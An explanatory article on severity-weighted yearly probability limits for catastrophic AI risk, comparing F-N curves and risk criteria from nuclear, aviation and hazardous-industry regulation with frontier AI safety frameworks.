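# Severity-weighted probability limits for catastrophic AI risk

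## What does a yearly limit on the probability of catastrophe mean?

A probability limit caps how likely a specified kind of disaster may be, usually within one year, before whoever runs the activity has to stop it or make it safer. Regulators have set such limits for aircraft, nuclear reactors, hazardous cargo and rocket launches. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A severity-weighted limit lowers the permitted probability as the potential harm increases, so an accident that could kill ten thousand people has to be rarer than one that could kill ten.

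The idea has spread to artificial intelligence because people fear some very large harms from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A terrorist group might build a biological weapon with a model's help, or a system might escape its developer's control. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed commitments on such risks, and companies have since published safety frameworks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that these frameworks mostly define levels of model ability that trigger precautions. A limit on the probability of disaster is a different kind of rule from these ability thresholds.

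### Probability, frequency and expected deaths

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean the chance of something bad or the bad thing itself, but safety engineers mean both together. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), defines it more strictly as the probability that a specified undesirable event will occur in a specified period. The regulator adds that nobody can reduce a risk to one quantity, because it always has at least two components. Severity is how bad the outcome is. It can be measured in injuries, money or ruined land, but the usual unit is deaths, which is what severity means here unless another unit is given.

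Likelihood can be expressed as a frequency or a probability. A frequency is the average number of events per year and can be greater than one, while a probability cannot. The Health and Safety Executive estimated that a fire killing ten or more people happens in Britain about once a year. If such fires occur independently at that average rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. For rare events the two are nearly equal. A frequency of 0.0001 a year, for example, gives a yearly probability of 0.000099995. People who write about catastrophes therefore tend to use the two words interchangeably, which is harmless as long as the numbers are small.

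Expected deaths are the average number of deaths a year. To find them, multiply each possible outcome's deaths by its yearly frequency and add up the results:

expected deaths = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

An accident that kills 10 people and has a frequency of 1 in 100 a year contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year, and so does one that kills 1,000 people and has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Expected deaths are useful for comparing hazards, but TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, notes that a single expected value doesn't show whether it comes from many small accidents or a few enormous ones.

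A regulator who looks only at individual risk, the yearly probability that one particular person dies, loses the same information. Suppose that 1,000 people live around a chemical plant and that each faces a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of dying because of it. Expected deaths, which *Risk Metrics*, from the Norwegian university NTNU, calls "potential loss of life", are the number of people times the individual risk, so here they are 0.1 a year. But the plant could cause those deaths one at a time, about one every ten years, or in a single explosion that kills all 1,000 people once in 10,000 years. A resident who cares only about her own survival has no reason to prefer one to the other, but the country may well have one. The two cases differ in societal risk, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) defines, following the safety literature, as the probability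 of an event with many fatalities.

The Health and Safety Executive illustrated the gap with the example of a supermarket near a hazardous plant, on a site where a householder would face a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk. Each shopper's own risk would be very small because she spends so little time there, but a major accident would be a disaster because the shop is full of people. The regulator also said that people take one large accident more seriously than the same number of scattered deaths because it causes wider disruption and raises questions of responsibility and public accountability that individual accidents do not.

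For AI the gap is far wider. The Health and Safety Executive suggested that a risk to an individual of 1 in a million a year might be broadly acceptable. Across eight billion people, that would allow an average of 8,000 deaths a year, which is equivalent to one event that kills eight million people every thousand years. A figure chosen for people who live near a power station does little to restrain a technology that could harm people anywhere, so limits on catastrophic AI risk have to address societal risk directly.

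### Risk thresholds and their stand-ins

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or company accepts. Koessler and colleagues give an example with the numbers left blank, in which an AI system must not add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause X amount of economic damage.

A capability threshold, unlike a probability limit, is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safety measures, such as the ability to give a user workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Model ability does not by itself determine how probable an attack is. That also depends on how many people want to carry one out, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. A compute threshold is even less directly related to the probability of an attack, because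 it measures only the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm, but both relationships are loose.

Developers and lawmakers use these stand-ins because they are easier to measure than risk. The terms for the two have not always been distinct. Koessler and colleagues point out that the "risk thresholds" in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, were levels of capability. A later version does describe a severity: thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But a risk threshold also needs a likelihood, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found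 no quantitative probability attached to any of the specific risks in that version.

### What a limit has to specify

A limit of "no more than 1 in 10,000 a year" is meaningful only once someone specifies which event it refers to, over what period and territory, through what chain of causes, and whose activity counts towards it. Each of these choices can affect how strict the limit is as much as the number itself does.

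SB 53 defines a catastrophe fairly precisely. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The law sets no probability threshold and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It also matters whether a regulator sets one limit for all dangers or a separate limit for each. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. By the same logic, a limit on AI-assisted biological attacks alone should be tighter than a limit on AI catastrophes of every kind.

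**The period.** If the yearly probability p stays constant and one year's luck does not affect the next, the probability of at least one event in n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 each year, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. The same formula can be rearranged to convert a forecast over several years into a yearly probability. A 10% chance of catastrophe over five years implies a yearly probability of 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1%. If that rate continued for a hundred years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 88%. Comparing a five-year forecast with a yearly limit without converting it is therefore a serious mistake. If a limit is quoted as "1 in 10,000" with no period, readers cannot tell whether it is strict or lax.

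The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful for AI because each generation of models differs from the last. A ten per cent risk over five years could mean almost no risk in the first year and most of it in the fifth. It can also be unclear which year an event belongs to. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month window might suit companies' business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. If a model released in 2026 made possible an attack in 2029, the attack would fall outside that window. A regulator could avoid this by counting all the harm that follows from a year's decisions, whenever it occurs, but would then have to forecast further ahead.

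A yearly limit has to specify the territory it covers. American nuclear regulators consider individual risk within one mile of a plant and societal risk within fifty miles. An AI service has no comparable radius, because its customers and the targets of anyone who misuses it may be in any country. A limit that counted only deaths in the developer's home country would miss most of the people exposed.

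A limit on the probability of catastrophe must specify how closely a harm has to be tied to a model to count. One legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the model. Used alone, that test would count too many harms, because a widely used model will play some small part in many events. Under SB 53, the test is whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law also excludes risks from publicly accessible information. Koessler and colleagues suggest one possible rule, under which a limit would cover only harms stemming directly from an AI system's development, deployment or use. That would include an attack by a criminal who used the system, but not harm to workers it displaced.

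If a danger existed before AI, a limit will usually apply to the marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a stated baseline. Suppose that the yearly probability of a certain kind of attack is 1% in a world without AI models, 1.19% once a rival's model is on the market, and 1.2% after a second company releases its own. The second company's release adds 0.01 percentage points if the baseline includes the rival's model, but it brings the total increase over the world without AI to 0.2 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers use several incompatible baselines, including their own earlier models and their competitors' models. If the baseline moves up with every release, each increase can look negligible while the total risk keeps rising.

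Britain's nuclear regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, first applied a yearly limit to a whole programme of reactors, then switched to a limit for each plant. In 1988 it judged that one considerable accident per 10,000 years, meaning one that could eventually kill 100 to 1,000 people, would be just tolerable from a whole programme of modern reactors. With 20 reactors, each could contribute only 1 in 200,000 a year on average. The regulator moved to a limit per plant in its 1992 revision because nobody knew what risks future designs would carry and decisions about new stations would come one at a time. A limit per plant is easier to enforce, but it doesn't cap the total risk, which grows with every plant that opens.

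An AI regulator would face the same choice, with less agreement about what counts as a unit. If ten developers each run a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the most the limit allows, and their risks are independent, the industry runs a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the limit applies to each model instead, and each developer runs five, the industry's risk is about 1 in 200 a year. Models, unlike reactors, also pass to other firms, which fine-tune them, build them into products and sell those products on. Ziosi and colleagues observe that there is little practical guidance on where one organisation's responsibility ends in such a chain. Because the public bears the sum of these risks, a per-model limit seems hard to defend unless somebody is also adding them up.

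### The F-N curve

Even a well-specified limit needs a risk estimate to compare with it. The standard way to present this estimate for societal risk is a graph called the F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people. For example, an activity might have only two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people, at a frequency of 1 in 100 a year, and one that kills 1,000, at 1 in 10,000 a year.

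| Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of events killing exactly N | Yearly frequency of events killing N or more (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the curve, which is calculated by starting with the largest event and adding frequencies while moving towards smaller ones. Events that kill at least 10 people happen about once in 99 years, events that kill at least 100 happen once in 10,000 years, as do events that kill at least 1,000, and no event kills 10,000. The entry for 10 is 0.0101 rather than 0.01 because it includes the accident that kills 1,000. No accident in the example kills exactly 100 people, but the entry for 100 isn't zero because it also includes that larger accident.

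Some definitions of F differ slightly, so it is worth checking which one a graph uses. The glossary in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* defines F using accidents with *more than* a certain number of deaths, which would change the first entry in the table from 0.0101 to 0.0001. Analysts normally draw both axes on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies by ten, because frequencies and death tolls vary over many orders of magnitude.

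The expected number of deaths a year can also be calculated from the curve, by adding up F for every whole number of deaths from 1 upwards. The first ten values of 0.0101 make 0.101, and the 990 values of 0.0001 from 11 to 1,000 make 0.099, for a total of 0.2 deaths a year. Multiplying each accident's probability by its death toll and adding the results gives the same total. Unlike the total alone, the curve also shows that half of the expected deaths come from the rarer accident. In some industries, regulators draw a limit line on the graph and compare the curve with it at every death toll.

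A rule that events killing 1,000 or more people may happen no more than once in 10,000 years tests the curve at only one point. The activity in the table barely passes, and it would still pass if its larger accident killed a million people. Under a fixed probability target like this, severity helps determine which events count as catastrophes, but the permitted probability is the same for all of them. Should the limit also tighten as the possible death toll grows?

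## What goes wrong when the limit ignores how bad the catastrophe is?

Suppose a regulator approves an AI system only if its yearly chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people is at most 1 in 10,000. Three developers apply, and each of their systems has just one possible accident.

| System | Deaths in the accident | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
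| A | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | Yes |
| B | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| C | 900 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | Yes |

Systems A and B are both exactly at the limit, although B's accident would kill 100,000 times as many people as A's. System C's accident falls 100 deaths short of the definition of a catastrophe, so the regulator never considers its probability, and System C would pass even if the accident happened every year.

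### Four objections to a single cut-off

The most serious objection is that Systems A and B face the same limit, although their accidents are equally likely and B's would be far worse. Anyone who thinks more deaths are worse than fewer should want a stricter limit for B, even if they don't accept expected deaths as the right measure.

Under a fixed probability target, the more dangerous of two designs can pass while the safer one fails. A system with a 2 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people misses the target, though it would cause 0.2 expected deaths a year. A replacement with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people would meet the target, despite causing 100 expected deaths a year.

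The target does not limit the probability of accidents below the cut-off. System C causes nine times as many expected deaths as System A, yet only A is at the limit. Giving extra weight to larger accidents is unlikely to justify this. For A to be as bad as C, an accident with 1,000 deaths would have to count ten times as heavily as one with 900, and it is hard to think of a reason why it should. The regulator could add a second rule for smaller accidents, but that would be a step towards a limit that varies with severity.

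The sudden change at the boundary also means that a small change in assumptions can determine whether a system exceeds the limit. Nobody can predict the death toll of an AI disaster to within a hundred people. If an analyst assumes that hospitals respond a little more slowly, System C's 900 deaths might become 1,100, and the system would go from facing no limit to exceeding the limit tenfold. Its developer has an incentive to prefer the assumption that gives 900.

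Developers also have a reason to argue for a higher cut-off. The AI company Anthropic's first safety framework defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that such figures lack a clear justification, and that a company could press for a higher death threshold so that its system fell into a lower risk class with lighter rules. Anthropic's framework set no probability limit, but the problem would be worse if it had, because raising the cut-off from 1,000 deaths to 2,000 in the example above would free System A from any limit.

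Finally, developers get almost no credit under a fixed target for making an accident smaller. Suppose System B's developer pays for early-warning systems and vaccine stockpiles that would hold the death toll to one million. Expected deaths fall from 10,000 a year to 100, but the system is as close to the limit as before. If System A's developer halves the probability of its accident, that saves only 0.05 expected deaths a year but leaves the system comfortably within the limit. A company that spent its safety budget purely on compliance would put nearly all of it into prevention, and would pay to limit the damage only if it could get the death toll below 1,000.

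### Core damage and large releases in nuclear power

These objections apply, with some qualifications, to targets that American nuclear regulators have used for decades. The best known target concerns core damage, which happens when a reactor's fuel loses cooling and overheats. In 1983, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a trial objective that the likelihood of a large-scale core melt should normally be below 1 in 10,000 per year of a reactor's operation. The Commission left this figure out of its final policy in 1986 but later endorsed it as a benchmark for judging its regulations, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

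A core damage target is the same whether the melted core stays inside its containment building or its radioactive material drifts over a city. The NRC therefore also tried to limit releases. In its 1986 policy, it proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it did not define "large". In 1989 the staff suggested defining a large release as one that could cause an early death outside the plant. The Commission asked for a definition based on the release itself, not the site. After four years of attempts, the staff recommended giving up, and in 1993 the Commission agreed.

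In 1997 the NRC staff proposed a different measure, large *early* release frequency, with a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. It covers significant releases that occur before people nearby have effectively evacuated and that could quickly harm their health. This is closer to what the public cares about than core damage, but a release that barely meets the definition still counts the same as one many times larger. The guideline is also the same whether a reactor is near a large town or in a remote area. The NRC accounts for population partly through separate rules that favour remote sites.

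*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with older industries, presents the core damage and large release figures as levels that American nuclear operators must demonstrate they meet. But in 1990 the NRC said that risk studies were too uncertain for its numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements, and it intended the safety goals for judging regulations in general. The figures are therefore a weaker precedent for a binding probability limit on AI than the paper's description implies.

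The NRC has two health objectives above these targets, one for prompt deaths from accidents and the other for cancer deaths. Each limits the risk to people near a plant to 0.1% of the corresponding risk they already face. The Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective limited individual risk, although the Commission presented it as a limit for the surrounding population, at first within 50 miles and later within 10. The limit did not depend on how many people were affected.

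The advisory committee's 1980 proposal was more sensitive to severity. It limited total deaths and gave slightly more weight to accidents that killed many people at once, but the Commission left those limits out of its final policy. Bier, Corradini and colleagues concluded in *Development of an Updated Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety* (2014) that American policy had never contained a true societal-risk goal.

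Roh, Bier and colleagues (2015), in *Development of a societal-risk goal for nuclear power safety*, argued that the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima showed how much disruption can follow even when few people die. At Fukushima, evacuation kept radiation doses low but forced many people from their homes for long periods. An accident of that kind could meet both American health objectives however often it happened, because neither objective counts relocation. A project summary, *Development of an Updated Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety*, describes one possible remedy, which is to use relocation as a measure of severity. To see whether this would work, the researchers modelled accidents at various American sites and estimated how many people would have to move and for how long.

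The NRC has considered this gap more than once. Its staff acknowledged in 1997 that no goal covered land contamination, which Chernobyl had shown could be a major consequence. In 2000 they advised against setting a numerical goal because they could not predict such consequences well enough. After Fukushima, most of the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore changing its regulatory framework to deal with economic harm, but in 2013 the Commission chose to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead.

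Core damage targets can also miss accidents that start outside the reactor core. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, objected that plant risk studies considered only core damage, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. Dangers outside the definition do not count towards the limit, as with System C.

The nuclear rules handle measures that make an accident smaller better than the simple example does. For a group of new designs, the NRC accepted a second target, under which the containment should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents. The advisory committee thought such a pair of targets could keep designers from protecting the core very well but neglecting the containment. But the second target can produce odd results. A plant that suffers core damage once in 10,000 years and whose containment fails one time in ten meets both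 targets, with a containment failure about once in 100,000 years. If a plant suffers core damage only once in a million years but its containment fails half the time, it has such a failure once in two million years. These failures are twenty times rarer than at the first plant, yet the second plant misses the containment target. The Commission saw this danger and told its staff not to set the target in a way that discouraged prevention.

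### One figure per flight-hour for every aircraft?

American aviation regulators set probability limits according to the severity of the failure, from a minor fault to the loss of the plane. The limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour, but for small aircraft the limits also depend on the type of plane. *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, divides these aircraft into four classes.

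| Class | Typical aircraft | Limit for each catastrophic failure, per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, 6,000 pounds or less | 1 in 1 million |
| II | Several engines or a turbine, 6,000 pounds or less | 1 in 10 million |
| III | More than 6,000 pounds | 1 in 100 million |
| IV | Commuter planes | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA still lists this guidance as active. The FAA based its limits on past accident rates, not on severity. Lectromec, an aviation company, does explain the stricter rules for larger aircraft by severity, since heavier planes generally carry more people. The FAA started from the record of light single-engine planes, which had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight-hours in poor visibility. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, which gives 1 in 100,000. The FAA assumed that a plane has about ten possible catastrophic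 failures and divided the figure equally among them, which gives 1 in a million for each. Heavier planes had better safety records, so they got stricter limits.

Deaths alone cannot explain the grading. If a Class I plane carries 4 people and a commuter plane carries 20, the commuter plane carries five times as many people, but its limit is a thousand times stricter. At those limits, each catastrophic failure would cause 4 expected deaths per million flight-hours in the Class I plane and 0.02 in the commuter plane.

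The other reason was cost, since many owners could not afford the equipment if makers of light aircraft had to meet the limits for commuter planes. The FAA said that pilots' decisions cause most accidents and that modern displays help pilots understand where they are and what the weather is doing. A limit that is too strict can therefore lead to more deaths by keeping safety technology out of the cockpit. A newer standard for small aircraft does use the number of passengers, according to Lectromec, with one level for planes that carry at most one passenger and another for planes that carry two to six.

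At the top of the severity scale, the probability limit is fixed, so a commuter plane with 20 people aboard and an airliner with 400 both have a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, the airliner would cause twenty times as many expected deaths per flight-hour, which is a small gap next to the factor of 100,000 between Systems A and B. The number of seats limits how many people aboard can die, and each passenger faces the same risk per hour in either plane. Fixed limits do least harm when the possible accidents are roughly similar in size, which is not true of AI catastrophes.

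### What can be said for a fixed target

A fixed target is still attractive to a regulator who has to enforce it, because the regulator compares one estimate with one number and everyone knows in advance what counts as a failure. Koessler and colleagues point out that once companies have seen a risk estimate, they have strong incentives to argue that the risk is acceptable, and that a threshold set beforehand makes this harder. They add that the same threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Both points apply equally to a graded limit published in advance, so neither is a reason to prefer a fixed one. A fixed target is simpler, though, because only one event has to be estimated, which leaves the company and the regulator fewer assumptions to argue about.

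A better argument is that consequences are hard to predict. When the NRC first proposed its core melt limit in 1982, it cited the large uncertainties in accident studies, especially about consequences, as its reason. A full study of a reactor accident has three levels, which cover, in order, core damage, the release of radioactive material, and harm to people. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, an explanatory guide from What is Nuclear, notes that the first two levels are easier to complete, which is why designers can use core damage and early release targets to show approximate compliance with the health objectives.

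An AI regulator could limit the probability of a potentially harmful event, such as someone acquiring a biological weapon, instead of the probability of the final harm. Koessler and colleagues say that the likelihood of such an event is usually easier to estimate, but that it is harder to decide where to set the threshold. A regulator who caps the probability of acquisition at 1 in 10,000 a year must have some idea of how many people an attack would kill, or the number is arbitrary. The regulator still has to deal with uncertainty about the consequences, but only once, when setting the limit, and not in every assessment.

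Limiting the probability of an event is a useful stand-in for limiting harm only if the harm that follows from the event is fairly predictable. The NRC could use such a limit because it had existing plant studies to calibrate against. Its staff took the early release guideline of 1 in 100,000 from those studies, as the value needed to meet the objective for prompt deaths. The Commission also accepted that a different class of reactor might need a different figure. AI has no comparable set of studies, and a "catastrophe" might kill a thousand people or a billion.

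A regulator might instead choose a target so strict that even the worst accident would be tolerable at that probability. The failed attempt to define a large release gives this idea some support. In 1993 the staff concluded that, whatever definition they chose, a target of one in a million would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. But three years earlier, the Commission had thought the difference was within one order of magnitude. Nobody could tell how strict the target was without studying the consequences, which a simple target was supposed to make unnecessary.

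A fixed limit strict enough for System B would also burden developers of systems like A. To hold B to the 0.1 expected deaths a year that the original target allows A, the regulator would have to set the limit at one in a billion a year. If that limit applied to every system, A would also have to become 100,000 times safer, even though its accident could kill no more than 1,000 people. A developer might reasonably abandon a useful system that it could not make that safe. If the regulator relaxed the limit for systems like A to avoid this, the limit would no longer be fixed.

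### Considering severity without likelihood

The opposite mistake is to look only at how bad an outcome could be. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies were making this mistake when they set capability thresholds, mostly asking whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paying less attention to how likely the harm was. At least one company, Anthropic, planned to consider likelihood in future.

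Suppose a fourth system, D, could also kill 100 million people, but the chance is one in a trillion a year. Its expected deaths are 0.0001 a year, a thousandth of System A's. A company that considers only whether a disaster is possible would restrict D as tightly as B, which is 100 million times more likely to cause the same disaster. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds chosen this way can be too restrictive. This approach can also misdirect effort, since a company that treats every conceivable disaster as equally urgent has no basis for deciding which to work on first.

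It is less clear how far companies still do this. Behrens and Özcan describe AI developers as watching for loosely defined conditions that may trigger loosely defined precautions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found in 2026 that most company frameworks still relied on levels of model ability. Neither finding settles the matter, because a company may consider likelihood when it chooses a threshold but not publish the number. But outsiders cannot tell from such a threshold whether the company thought the disaster had a yearly chance of one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

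## How do other industries tie the permitted probability to severity?

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed judging reactor designs and sites by the likelihood and severity of accidents together. American regulators had been judging sites by a single hypothetical accident, the "maximum credible accident". The NRC defines this as the credible accident in a plant's lifetime that would expose the surrounding public to the most radiation. Analysts generally assumed that much of the core would melt, but that the containment building would hold and leak no faster than its design allowed.

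### Farmer's sloping line

This method depends heavily on which accidents count as "credible". An accident just likely enough to be credible could determine where a plant was built, while a slightly rarer one did not count, even if it would release far more radiation. For example, a molten core inside a broken containment building would be worse than the accident the analysts assumed. In effect, the regulators had a probability cut-off but had not put a number on it.

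Farmer thought this kind of regulation was arbitrary, according to Nuclear News, the magazine of the American Nuclear Society. He objected to "design basis accidents", the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for. He wanted analysts to examine a spectrum of accidents with different probabilities and consequences. He plotted accident probabilities against severity, using international standards for the health effects of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that can escape from a damaged reactor. A line across the graph marked the highest probability he would allow for each level of harm.

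Because Farmer's line sloped downwards, designers had to account for very large releases even if they were rare, but they didn't have to prove them impossible. If an accident fell above the line, they could make it rarer or smaller. A horizontal line would have set the same probability target for every accident, while a vertical line would have forbidden every accident above a certain size, however improbable.

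In *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, Beninson and Lindell describe such lines as a way to mark foreseen risks as unacceptable when their expected harm exceeds a preset limit. But if a regulator tests each accident separately, a plant could have fifty possible accidents just below the line and still pass. The F-N curve avoids this by combining all the accidents.

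### Severity bands in aviation

Aviation regulators set a separate probability limit for each severity category instead of using a continuous line. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for small aircraft covers milder failures as well as catastrophic ones. It sets the following limits for commuter planes.

| Failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some extra work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
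| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Very small safety margins, possible death or serious injury of an occupant | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | 1 in 1 billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter. The binding regulation requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", and the numbers are guidance on what the regulator will accept as proof.

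An engineer first lists what each system on the plane does and asks what would happen if it stopped. Suppose the pilots of a commuter plane would probably crash if they lost every display of the plane's attitude while flying in cloud. The engineer classes that failure as catastrophic, so the limit is one in a billion per flight-hour. A single display computer that fails once in 100,000 hours exceeds that limit by a factor of 10,000. With two such computers that fail independently, the chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is 1 in 10 billion, which meets the limit.

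But the computers may not be independent. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply, the pilots lose both displays about once in 10 million hours. That is a hundred times too often, so the engineer has to separate the power supplies or add a third display of a different kind. If losing the displays were only a major failure, one computer would be enough.

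With these bands, engineers only have to choose among four descriptions instead of predicting a death toll. This works because a failure usually has a fairly predictable effect on the flight. At a chemical plant, the number of deaths may depend on the wind and on who is nearby, so regulators of hazardous plants more often set limits in numbers of deaths.

### Limits on many deaths in one accident

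Britain's Health and Safety Executive says the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people "should be regarded as intolerable" if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year, as quoted in Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Risk acceptance criteria*. The wording is that of guidance rather than a statutory maximum.

On its own, the British figure is a fixed probability target. To make it vary with severity, someone has to draw a line through that point and choose its slope. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to deaths (a slope of 1), the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year. If it falls with the square of deaths (a slope of 2), the limit is 1 in 2 million a year.

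The Netherlands has used a slope of 2 for hazardous plants. Its limit line for a single plant is

F = 0.001 / N²

so accidents that kill 10 or more people may happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill 100 or more no more than once in 10 million years. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the Dutch engineering textbook, this line is a reference value. Local authorities may approve a plant above it if they justify the decision, and they must also justify accepting the risk from a plant below it. Individual risk has a firmer limit of 1 in a million a year, which Dutch law treats as an environmental quality requirement.

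Hong Kong's guidelines for hazardous installations use a slope of 1, with a limit of F = 0.001 / N, but only up to 1,000 deaths. Accidents that could kill more than 1,000 people are unacceptable at any frequency. Flanders in Belgium has the same cut-off, but a slope of 2 below it. Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories survey these rules in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020). They note that a ban effectively sets the permitted frequency at zero, and that it is hard to prove this limit has been met. Many analysts therefore let the line keep sloping downwards for very large accidents.

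Such a ban may suit a chemical plant, because the city can move the plant or reduce the chemicals stored there until no accident could reach the cut-off. Nobody can similarly shrink the population that a widely used AI system might affect. A regulator that applied the Hong Kong rule literally to AI would have to forbid any system with even a remote chance of causing more than 1,000 deaths.

### Two lines and the region between them

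Many regulators draw two limit lines. Risks above the upper line are intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. Risks below the lower line are broadly acceptable, and companies normally don't have to reduce them further. Between the lines, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Koessler and colleagues trace this framework to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and it has since spread to nuclear power, shipping and spaceflight.

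The American fire safety standard for liquefied natural gas plants, NFPA 59A, sets the upper line for societal risk at F = 0.001 / N and the lower line at F = 0.00001 / N. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, a frequency above 1 in 100,000 a year is therefore intolerable, and one below 1 in 10 million is acceptable. If a plant's frequency is 1 in a million, its owner has to look for ways to reduce it.

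In *Risk Criteria*, the safety consultant Lewis (2007) warns that people often assume a risk is ALARP just because it falls between the lines. The company still has to identify possible safety measures and adopt each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose an offshore platform causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, and a new valve would halve that for the platform's remaining 30 years, preventing 0.15 expected deaths. Lewis gives £6 million per death prevented as a typical figure for the British offshore industry, so the company should be willing to pay about £900,000 for the valve, net of any savings from avoided damage.

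The company must be willing to spend more when the risk is close to intolerable. Haugen and Rausand report that the Health and Safety Executive calls for a factor of 10 in cost-benefit calculations near the upper limit. But cost per death prevented, like expected deaths, does not reflect how many people die at once. Unless the regulator adds a further weight, severity affects which region a risk falls into but not how much the company must spend within the middle region.

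The Federal Railroad Administration survey gives practical reasons for having two lines. The lower line keeps regulators from burdening activities that pose little danger, and applicants can see from the upper line which projects are not worth submitting. The weakness is the ALARP test, which applies between the lines. Koessler and colleagues cite critics who find it vague and say that it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. Lewis adds that errors or uncertain data can make cost-benefit calculations vary widely, and that these calculations should support engineering judgement, not replace it.

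French planners use a grid instead of lines for land near hazardous plants. One side has five classes of probability and the other has five levels of severity, based on how many people an accident would expose to lethal or irreversible effects. Some combinations are acceptable, some are forbidden, and planners may allow those in between once the operator has taken all practicable safety measures. An existing site may have no more than five possible accidents in the worst of the in-between combinations. Grids normally ignore the cumulative effect of several accidents, as TU Delft points out, and this cap partly corrects for that.

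### How far regulators disagree

The limits differ greatly when the possible death toll is large. The formulas in the Federal Railroad Administration survey give these upper limits for accidents that kill 1,000 or more people.

| Rule | Applies to | Highest tolerable frequency a year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, dangerous goods | Communities near roads, railways and ports | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hong Kong | One hazardous installation | 1 in 1 million |
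| NFPA 59A | One liquefied natural gas plant | 1 in 1 million |
| Flanders | One hazardous installation | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | One hazardous installation | 1 in 1 billion |
| Switzerland | One installation or 100 metres of road tunnel | 1 in 1 billion |

The most lenient limit allows such an accident 100,000 times as often as the strictest. Koessler and colleagues, who draw on the same survey, report an equally wide range for the levels regulators find acceptable, from 1 in a million a year in Britain to 1 in 100 billion in Switzerland. But the survey's formula gives 1 in 10 million for Britain, so the British level may be closer to 10,000 times the Swiss one.

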